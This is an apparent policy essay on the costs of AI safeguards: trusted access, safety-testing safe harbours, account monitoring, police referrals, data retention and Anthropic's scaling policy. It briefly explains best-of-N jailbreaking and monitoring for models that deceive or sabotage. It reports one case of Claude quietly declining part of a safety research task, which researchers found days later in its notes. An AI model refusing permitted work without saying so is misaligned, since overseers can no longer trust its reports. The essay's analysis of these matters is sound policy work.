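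Trusted access is further along in cybersecurity, where the dual-use problem is just as clear. The security company Escape, which joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and a programme at Anthropic, gives the example of asking a model to find a broken permission check and prove that someone could exploit it. That describes an attack, but defenders do the same thing to find the flaw before attackers do.

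Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, so security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. Each level includes Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with fewer classifiers blocking requests. Applicants need a paid plan, an account with billing set up, or access through a cloud provider or other platform. Anthropic excludes people on its free plan. Programmers don't need to join for everyday work on securing their software.

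A separate programme, Project Glasswing, lets organisations that secure important software use Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported roughly 50 initial partners in April and about 150 more organisations in June. By June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, or about 200 each. This is one of the few figures on the benefits of looser access. It probably overstates what an ordinary security team would gain, because Anthropic chose organisations with unusually important software to protect.

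No comparable figure seems to be public for biology. In August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government, but it did not say how many. When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, it still expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon". Apart from those first participants, professional biologists waited at least twelve weeks after Fable 5's release for a way to use its full abilities in their work. Neither company appears to have published how long applicants wait or how many it turns down. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost research help trusted access has restored.

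An independent biologist can't meet OpenAI's requirement of an institutional agreement, and under Wybitul's scheme would have no employer to confirm an affiliation. A scientist in an unsupported country can't qualify for Anthropic's services even if the work is harmless. Wybitul accepts that unequal access and lost privacy are drawbacks and hopes better verification will reduce both.

Institutional checks are also limited as a safeguard because they show where someone works, which is only indirect evidence of what the work is for. The bird flu researcher worked in an institutional setting that Anthropic considered credible, and most scientists at Biopreparat could presumably have supplied a work address and a reference. The checks therefore depend heavily on the developer's judgement of the institution and its government. They work better against a lone impostor than against a state programme,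 although state programmes are the threat that Anthropic cites to justify its strictest biology safeguards.

### Researchers who test the safeguards

Safeguards can also shut out the people who check whether they work. To find out whether a model will help with a weapon, a researcher has to send it the sort of request an attacker would send. The company's monitoring system may not distinguish between the two, and the researcher may lose the account. For example, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that Midjourney banned Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce images very close to copyrighted film stills.

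In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues found that company terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety testing, because some researchers fear a lawsuit or a suspended account. They asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect those people's accounts from suspension.

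An attacker could claim to be a tester to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, which would also keep a company from choosing its own critics. They wanted researchers who lost access to be able to appeal. Vetting would not stop every impostor, and a tester with expertise might learn something dangerous from a successful attack. A safe harbour is therefore easier to justify for tests of bias, privacy or copyright than for tests that could produce instructions for a biological weapon.

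For those riskier tests, companies can run their own programmes, such as Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks. A bounty encourages people to find the faults a company is looking for, but it does little for researchers studying questions the company hasn't considered. For similar reasons, Longpre and colleagues considered companies' researcher access programmes a poor substitute for independent testing, because they admit a narrow range of people and are not independent of the company's interests.

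### Moving to open models

Researchers whom a company excludes may use another model. Many alternatives are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. In September 2026 the genomics researcher Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick compared some of these models with Claude on a question from their field. *Asking open models about molecular biology* was published on Constantinides's website, bede.im, and gives the results.

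Saponin is a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells. Laboratories can use it with an enzyme to remove human DNA from a patient's sample, which makes the DNA of any infecting microbes easier to find. Constantinides and Quick asked each model to research how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded their reports between 60% and 85%. One of the two best reports came from a DeepSeek model and cost five cents to produce.

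Quick wrote the comparison's only prompt and graded the answers. The grades can't reliably rank the models, since the same DeepSeek model scored 60% at one effort setting and 85% at a higher one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, so the authors could have got a good answer from an Anthropic model. The comparison does show that the newer Opus 5.5 blocked a question that Opus 5 had answered well. A notice to users said that Opus 5.5 was more capable and had "stronger safeguards as a result".

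If open models can answer a question equally well, blocking it harms researchers less, because they can go elsewhere. It also does less to stop attackers, who can do the same, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did. When either group leaves, the developer loses the chance to notice a suspicious project. The saponin question is probably one that open models can answer equally well. Blocking is easier to justify when no open model can do the task, but trusted access then matters most because legitimate researchers have no alternative.

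## Monitoring, stored conversations and reports to the police

Unlike work on a downloaded open model, conversations with a company's hosted model usually pass through automated monitoring, even if no safeguard blocks them. Most users never notice this, but some lose their accounts as a result, and a few are contacted by the police.

One of those few was a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early on September 26, 2026, she told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her on a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison, and she told them she used Claude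 like a diary.

### From automated scan to human reader

Software is the first to examine a message like hers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The systems analyse users' behaviour as well as what they write.

Running a powerful model over every conversation would be expensive. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan from 2024 in which a small model scans every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. This monitoring runs separately from the real-time filters, so it doesn't slow the answer down. Cases that need judgement go to human reviewers.

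OpenAI's reviewers see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for deeper investigation. Reading more of the conversation is more intrusive, but it also protects users from being misunderstood, since a line from a crime novel can look like a threat on its own.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) sets out who can access the business conversations that the company began storing in June 2026. Under these rules, employees cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and cannot alter the log of their access.

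Neither company appears to publish how many conversations its reviewers read and then dismiss. The users in these cases have done nothing wrong and probably never find out that a reviewer read their conversations, so only the companies can count this loss of privacy.

### Bans and appeals

If reviewers confirm a serious violation, the company usually closes the account. Users of both companies can appeal. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the company's totals for late 2024. The later page *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 updates give the rest.

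| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Reversals may have risen faster because Anthropic's detection started making more mistakes or because its staff started judging appeals more generously, but the totals don't show which.

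The 42,000 reversals amount to only 0.4% of the bans, but most banned users never appealed, so the number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000. If every banned user had as good a case as those who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong, but the true number is almost certainly far lower because spammers with thousands of throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic's totals also combine all kinds of violations, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many people lost accounts because of safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

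### How OpenAI's rule on police reports changed

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before committing suicide.

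In a letter to a Canadian minister on February 26, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company's reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for reporting to the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity. Some of them wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

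The rule for referring cases to the police was strict at that time. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reported that OpenAI might refer a case if reviewers saw "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By the time of the letter, OpenAI no longer expected a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before referring a case, and mental health and behavioural experts were helping with difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

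Some of this change came before the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago". OpenAI made the newer promises after meeting Canadian ministers, who, The Logic reported, had threatened to change the law quickly. It agreed to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. The public policy it issued in April still requires an "imminent and credible" risk of "harm", but drops the words "serious physical".

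OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the looser rule produced more reports, or how many of those reports concerned harmless people. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised to include the number of account bans or a count of referrals by country.

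### The case for earlier reports, and the objections

In Florida, an early report from OpenAI led police to a frightened woman who was already being stalked. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays reporting by *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT about a break-up and then about plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local police visited the woman to check that she was safe. She had saved screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages. The man pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her.

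People who plan violence don't always describe it in full, so a company that waits for a target and a date before calling the police will miss some of them. As with a classifier's safety margin, a report can make sense even when an attack is unlikely, because missing a mass shooting is much worse than an unnecessary police visit. But a mistaken report does far more harm than a blocked question, so reporting a user requires much stronger evidence.

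The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't settle how strong that evidence should be. OpenAI can easily say in hindsight that it would now report that account, but the same rule would also send the police to people with similar accounts who would never hurt anyone, and it is harder to know how many of them there are.

When OpenAI's earlier policy became widely known in 2025, Futurism asked how the company would locate users. It also warned that someone could impersonate another person and type threats to get armed police to raid that person's home. Some readers objected that armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse.

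Police may also receive only the user's half of the conversation. The records in the Florida stalking case contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, though police also had the messages he had sent to the woman. In Brazil, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son spent 54 days in custody after a report from OpenAI. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only his side of the chat. Without the replies, a court can't see whether the user was writing fiction or whether the chatbot encouraged him.

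Anthropic has published less about its threshold. Its support documents allow it to disclose information in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the documents don't explain who decides or by what standard. Brinsa describes a user who claimed on a Friday in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday. That is a long delay for an emergency, unless reviewers had only just seen the message. The user said it was a joke and had not been arrested as of early September.

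The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counted at least nine police reports by Anthropic that year about threats to its staff and offices. Five of those reports were about Claude chats. The small local outlet reported that the company handed over identifying information even when its own security staff doubted the threat. A company that has received threats has good reason to be careful, but a published standard is more important when the company is judging a case in which it may be the victim.

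Companies have less discretion over reporting child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and about 84% came from matching files with known images. Reporting a threat requires someone to judge what the user meant. If that judgment is wrong, the user may get their account back on appeal, but the police may already have visited them.

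### Identity checks

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's original ChatGPT account, but the attacker got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the police named the attacker. Checking users' identities makes it harder for banned users to return and for anyone to type threats in someone else's name.

In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This slows down people who open many accounts, but it excludes those without an accepted document and creates records that thieves might want. It also makes every later flag more serious, because the company or its verification partner can connect a flagged conversation to a legal name.

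OpenAI also estimates users' ages. ChatGPT is supposed to limit the practical information about weapons it gives to people it believes are under 18, even if they show no violent intent. The same limit would apply to an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager, and Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the system's error rate.

### Why safety teams want to store conversations

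Some attacks can't be detected from a single conversation. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one succeeds. If each version had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer that stores the requests can recognise the pattern and close the account, which it can't do if it deletes each request after checking it.

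Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that sophisticated misuse can be spread over several accounts, and that stolen login details are hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour. Stored data also lets investigators search past activity once they know what to look for, as Anthropic did when it checked 30 days of activity for research like that of the blocked biology accounts.

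On March 29, 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. It had promised to set a new public goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. On May 5 it announced that it would not set one, because it had already begun a "major project" on data retention for certain future models. That project led to the 30-day retention rule that took effect with Fable 5 on June 9. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing.

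The only purpose Anthropic has given for the internal report is to improve safeguards. It has not published the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the report accounts for the loss of privacy.

Retention rules now differ widely:

| Service | How long the company keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans, if the user allows training | Five years under terms announced in August 2025 |
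| Fable and Mythos models for businesses without an exemption | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs by default, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Not stored in these logs, except for images suspected of showing child abuse |

The Stack reported the five-year retention period when Anthropic announced it, and OpenAI lists its retention periods in its developer documentation. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API set a period of 55 days. Google could keep chats from its consumer Gemini apps for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, after separating the chats from the user's account.

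If an attacker works on a weapon for months, the earliest conversations may be deleted under a 30-day limit before the last ones look suspicious. Longer storage would help investigators but expose more innocent conversations to leaks, court orders and snooping by employees. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many attacks it caught only because it had stored the data, which is the figure that would best justify the rule.

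### Designs that expose less

Business customers, especially banks and others in regulated industries, objected to the 30-day rule. In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. By September, Anthropic had relaxed the rule, CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention while Anthropic prepared a new system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

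In this case, a harm from a safeguard did change a company's decision. Anthropic accepted weaker monitoring of some customers for the time being, to protect their privacy and keep their business. Those customers had lawyers, large budgets and a rival supplier, and Anthropic made no comparable offer to people who use Claude as a diary.

Under the new system, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons, and sends warnings directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read anything. This works well when a criminal has stolen a password from one of the customer's employees, because the customer wants to know. But if the customer is the one misusing the model, the warning goes to the suspect. Anthropic can reduce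 that danger by choosing carefully which organisations are eligible.

OpenAI's version gives the company slightly more information. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations. OpenAI staff see the type and severity of a suspected problem but not the text. Customers can choose to share the conversations when they appeal, so proving innocence may mean giving up the privacy that the system protects. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag.

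Other designs protect privacy by describing groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Clio, a tool that Anthropic researchers described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones, and gives each group a description without personal details. It drops groups that are too small, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them. Staff can then notice, without reading each chat, that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam, for example. But to ban those accounts, somebody has to link the group back to individual users.

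Anthropic also wants to automate more of its investigations. By January 2027 it aims to have a system that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks. Fewer people would then read private conversations. But Anthropic says that a human reviewer helps to clear false positives, so with less human review some users might wrongly lose their accounts.

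### Watching the staff

Employees can also misuse a model or sabotage its training, and they may have access to versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore includes a plan to reach an "eyes on everything" state inside the company by January 1, 2027. Anthropic intends to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

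The plan's complete record would make it harder to hide a change to a model, a benefit that monitoring customers lacks. Senior people could do the most damage by secretly changing a model, and Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry call for controls that cover even the chief executive.

This would reduce ordinary employees' privacy at work. Someone who suspects that the company is breaking its safety policy might hesitate to collect evidence if software is monitoring for unusual behaviour. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and in 2026 added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Its public plan does not specify how long it will keep the records, who may read them or how an employee could challenge a false alarm.

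### Whether people censor themselves

People who know that someone may read their conversations might avoid asking about an illness, a crime committed against them or an extreme political group. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Figures on blocks, bans or appeals do not include it, because the person never sends the question.

The best-known evidence comes from studies of government surveillance, not AI. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013, and a rising trend turned into a decline. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Neither study could establish why any particular person stopped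 reading or searching.

The effect might be smaller for chatbots if users don't realise that anyone can read their chats. The woman in Bonita Springs apparently wrote without much fear that anyone would read hers. Or the effect might be larger, because people tell chatbots more than they type into a search box, and they learn from news of arrests that a company may be watching. Anthropic could use a tool like Clio to check whether conversations about health, crime or violence became rarer after the Florida arrest made the news in October.

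## What the labs' frameworks tell assessors to count

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, deals with catastrophic risk and would not require the company to run such a check. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on December 2. Its introduction says Anthropic wants to make sure, "from the perspective of the world at large", that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. That aim seems broad enough to cover lost research and lost privacy, which are costs in the ordinary sense, but the detailed requirements are much narrower.

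### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Each report follows the usual steps from threats to residual risk, and describes the safeguards in place "along with discussion of their effectiveness". Finally, Anthropic makes what the policy calls a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why.

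The required contents include no entry for harm caused by safeguards. Assessors must add any other considerations "material to our risk analysis", which would cover a side effect that makes a catastrophe more likely, such as training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning, but would hardly cover a classifier blocking a student's biology question.

The determination leaves more room to count the harm done by safeguards. A model that refuses to help biologists does less good, so a careful assessor could subtract that loss from the model's benefits. In a hypothetical example, a model without safeguards would do 100 units of good, and the company can choose between two classifiers.

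| Classifier | Good lost | Residual risk | Net benefit if the assessor ignores the loss | Net benefit if the assessor counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 5 | 95 | 65 |
| Narrow | 10 | 6 | 94 | 84 |

The model passes with either classifier because the benefits exceed the residual risk in both cases. A company can therefore meet the requirement and still choose the worse safeguard. If the assessor ignores the loss, the broad classifier looks slightly better.

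Other clauses make it harder to loosen a safeguard than to tighten one. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust over time. If it departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it must report noteworthy changes and try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. For models that could help create novel weapons, it plans to extend its protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases", namely the most likely routes to such a weapon. Staff must therefore consider what attackers might gain before they narrow a classifier, but they have no matching duty to consider whom a wider one would block.

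One of Anthropic's public goals for its safety work shows the same imbalance. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set out to build a method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It reached the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. Jailbreaks found this way are reasons to strengthen the classifiers. A similar system could look for reasons to narrow them by searching for harmless questions they block.

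The policy also does not mention what the public loses when Anthropic holds back a whole model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Anthropic had to cover the danger of using Model 2 internally in its Risk Report, but no rule required it to estimate how much good releasing the model might have done.

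Three months later, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows Anthropic to pause in any circumstances. A pause is an unusually broad safeguard because it withholds the new model from patients and programmers as well as from attackers. It may well be worth it, but version 3.4 of the policy does not require the company to work out what patients and programmers lose by waiting.

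### The costs that Anthropic does write down

Anthropic is willing to consider the side effects of safety measures, and its current policy is based on one. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

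In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is a countervailing risk. Anthropic mentioned it and changed the policy because of it, but did not measure it. The company conceded that the situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, concludes that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

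The policy also accounts for some burdens on AI companies. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at similar or lower "effort or cost". A footnote on deciding which companies must submit risk analyses recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, but the policy has no equivalent footnote about unnecessary refusals to users.

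Anthropic requires outside reviewers to judge whether the redactions in a public Risk Report strike "a reasonable balance" between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. Reviewers could apply nearly the same test to a classifier by asking whether it strikes a reasonable balance between reducing the risk and serving the people it blocks.

Anthropic has also cut back or delayed safety work that got in the way of other safety work. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of some ambitious security research until the end of September because it expected the resources to improve safety more if used for a different goal. These trade-offs are easier to make than ones that involve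 a biologist's lost project, since both sides concern safety and the same company can see both.

### Who decides and who reviews

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues, mainly about weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releasing or developing models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from those two bodies only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

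These executives can choose a narrower safeguard if they think the broad one does too much harm, but the report they receive doesn't have to cover that harm. They may know about some of it anyway, because complaints from large customers probably reach a chief executive quickly, though complaints from students and independent researchers are less likely to.

Outside review does not fill this gap either. Anthropic asks reviewers whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether they disagree with any key claim. The only recommendations it requests are on how to reduce the identified risks further. A reviewer who thought a classifier was too broad could still object to the risk-benefit determination, and Anthropic does not restrict reviewers' opinions as long as they protect confidential information.

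The first reviews of the August 2026 report were about particular threats rather than the section in which Anthropic weighs benefits. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Their organisation, the AI evaluator METR, had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which METR thought it plausible the models had already crossed.

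About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that a risk-benefit determination exists without judging its quality. GovAI's reviewers valued the new reports for their transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

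### How Anthropic applied its cost-benefit test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, is over 100 pages long. Its section "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination" takes up less than one page. The preceding pages, about four in all, describe the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, under three headings: giving priority to especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about AI. The summary concludes that the company's development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep Anthropic in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

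Most benefits of this kind would remain even if the classifier worked badly. If Anthropic's filters wrongly blocked twice as many biologists, the company would still be at the frontier and could still publish research and advise governments. Only the benefit from especially useful applications would clearly shrink. A determination that relies mainly on the company's position is therefore insensitive to over-refusal, even when the assessors are honest.

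Anthropic's safeguards did less harm in February because its classifiers still blocked only a narrow set of biology questions. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not help well-resourced groups make novel weapons, and the only safeguard it listed against that threat was continued monitoring of the model's abilities. By the next report, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and was blocking almost all biology questions.

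The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi went through all 186 pages. By this account, Anthropic again concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test, listing benefits that included its support for some safety laws, work on the character and welfare of its models, openness about risks, and efforts to put AI to beneficial uses.

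The list of benefits also included robust safeguards and the company's data retention policy, which made business customers give up 30 days of privacy. An assessor who counts the protection a safeguard provides but not the privacy customers lose will overstate the safeguard's net benefit, and the error will be largest for the most intrusive safeguards.

For novel biological weapons, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that each threat actor would try to make one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per actor. With ten such actors, the total would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi reports. Anthropic also noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds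 of billions of dollars in expected damage.

These estimates are very rough. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thinks several of the inputs are far too low, especially the chance of accidental release. But they show that Anthropic will estimate figures for an event that has never happened if it considers the event important. Blocked research is easier to study in some ways, because the researchers exist and the company could ask them what they lost. Thezvi's account of the benefits includes no numbers.

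The overall ratings are harder to use than the probabilities. In June, Anthropic corrected a line in Fable 5's system card that mistakenly rated the alignment risk "low" instead of "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" after several security incidents. As thezvi remarks, neither term seems to have a strict definition. Without one, nobody can say how much benefit would justify a "low" risk, or how much lost benefit would make a safeguard not worth using.

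### False alarms that Anthropic counts

The August report does measure false positives in one place. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models for signs that a model is deceiving people or sabotaging its work. Automated monitors flag suspicious actions, other software filters out common false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining flagged actions a week. According to thezvi, this filtering reduces false positives about 185-fold. In two of the cases Anthropic tested, it also discarded most of the real problems.

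Here Anthropic measured the burden of false positives and accepted weaker detection to reduce it, because its researchers could not have read 185 times as many cases. When a classifier wrongly blocks a user, Anthropic loses no researcher's time, so these errors can accumulate without the company having to make a similar trade-off.

The report also describes a refusal that hindered Anthropic's own work. Researchers wanted Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, so they could study the problem. Claude agreed to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and the researchers found out three days later when they read its notes. Anthropic was troubled by this and listed it under safety process failures. In thezvi's view, the task was so dual-use that a refusal may have been reasonable, as long as Claude refused openly. A virologist whose project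 Fable 5 hands to a weaker model has a similar complaint, but the handoff does not count as a safety failure because the research is not about AI safety.

Another lapse could help measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests. For almost a year, a setting meant for internal use exempted outside contractors' traffic from the biology classifiers, affecting roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic was understandably worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. If it kept the contractors' exchanges, it could also run the classifiers over a sample and count the harmless requests they would have blocked. Contractors paid to rate a model's answers are not typical users, so the result would not apply directly to patients or scientists, but it would come from people whom the classifiers had never discouraged from asking.

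The table applies the three-step test to the main costs that Anthropic has acknowledged, inside and outside its policy.

| Cost | Where Anthropic mentions it | Has it published a measurement? | Has the cost changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone pause lets less careful developers set the pace | Scaling policy | No | Yes, it dropped an unconditional commitment |
| Effort of matching a competitor's safeguard | Scaling policy | No | It can, under the policy |
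| False alarms in internal monitoring | August Risk Report | Yes | Yes, it filters them and misses more real problems |
| Refusals of its own safety research | August Risk Report | One incident | Unclear |
| Late release of Fable 5 | Launch and August posts | Rough estimate of weeks or months | Yes, it released the model with a broad block |
| Harmless biology questions blocked | Launch and August posts | Partly | Yes, two months after release |
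| Dual-use research blocked | August post | No | Partly, through trusted access |
| Privacy lost through 30-day storage | Retention rules and later announcements | No | Yes, for eligible businesses |

The harms in the first four rows affect Anthropic or its safety work, and they appear in the policy and its reports. Those in the last four affect users, and Anthropic dealt with them mostly in product announcements, after customers or researchers had complained or while it was trying to avoid a delay. So the company can respond to harm from its safeguards, but its framework isn't what makes it do so.

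### Earlier frameworks from other developers

The frameworks that other large developers published between May 2024 and August 2025 also focus on whether protection is strong enough. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, staff write a report on the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. An internal advisory group reviews the report, and the company's leadership decides whether to deploy the model. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a blocked research project would fall far below that threshold.

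OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As with Anthropic's argument about a lone pause, how strict a safeguard has to be can then depend on what competitors do.

Google DeepMind came closer to acknowledging that safeguards can do harm when it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It said that strong security could slow innovation and make AI less widely accessible. It also said that its plan for a model that reached a warning threshold should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks. An assessor following that instruction would need to estimate the harm each safeguard does.

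In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI allowed that a model's benefits might outweigh a risk found by one particular test. Its example was a model that could help hackers but might help defenders more. This is an attempt to count lost protection as a harm, since blocking the model would leave defenders worse off. But it concerns whether to release the model, and a company could release it and still use a classifier that blocks most security work.

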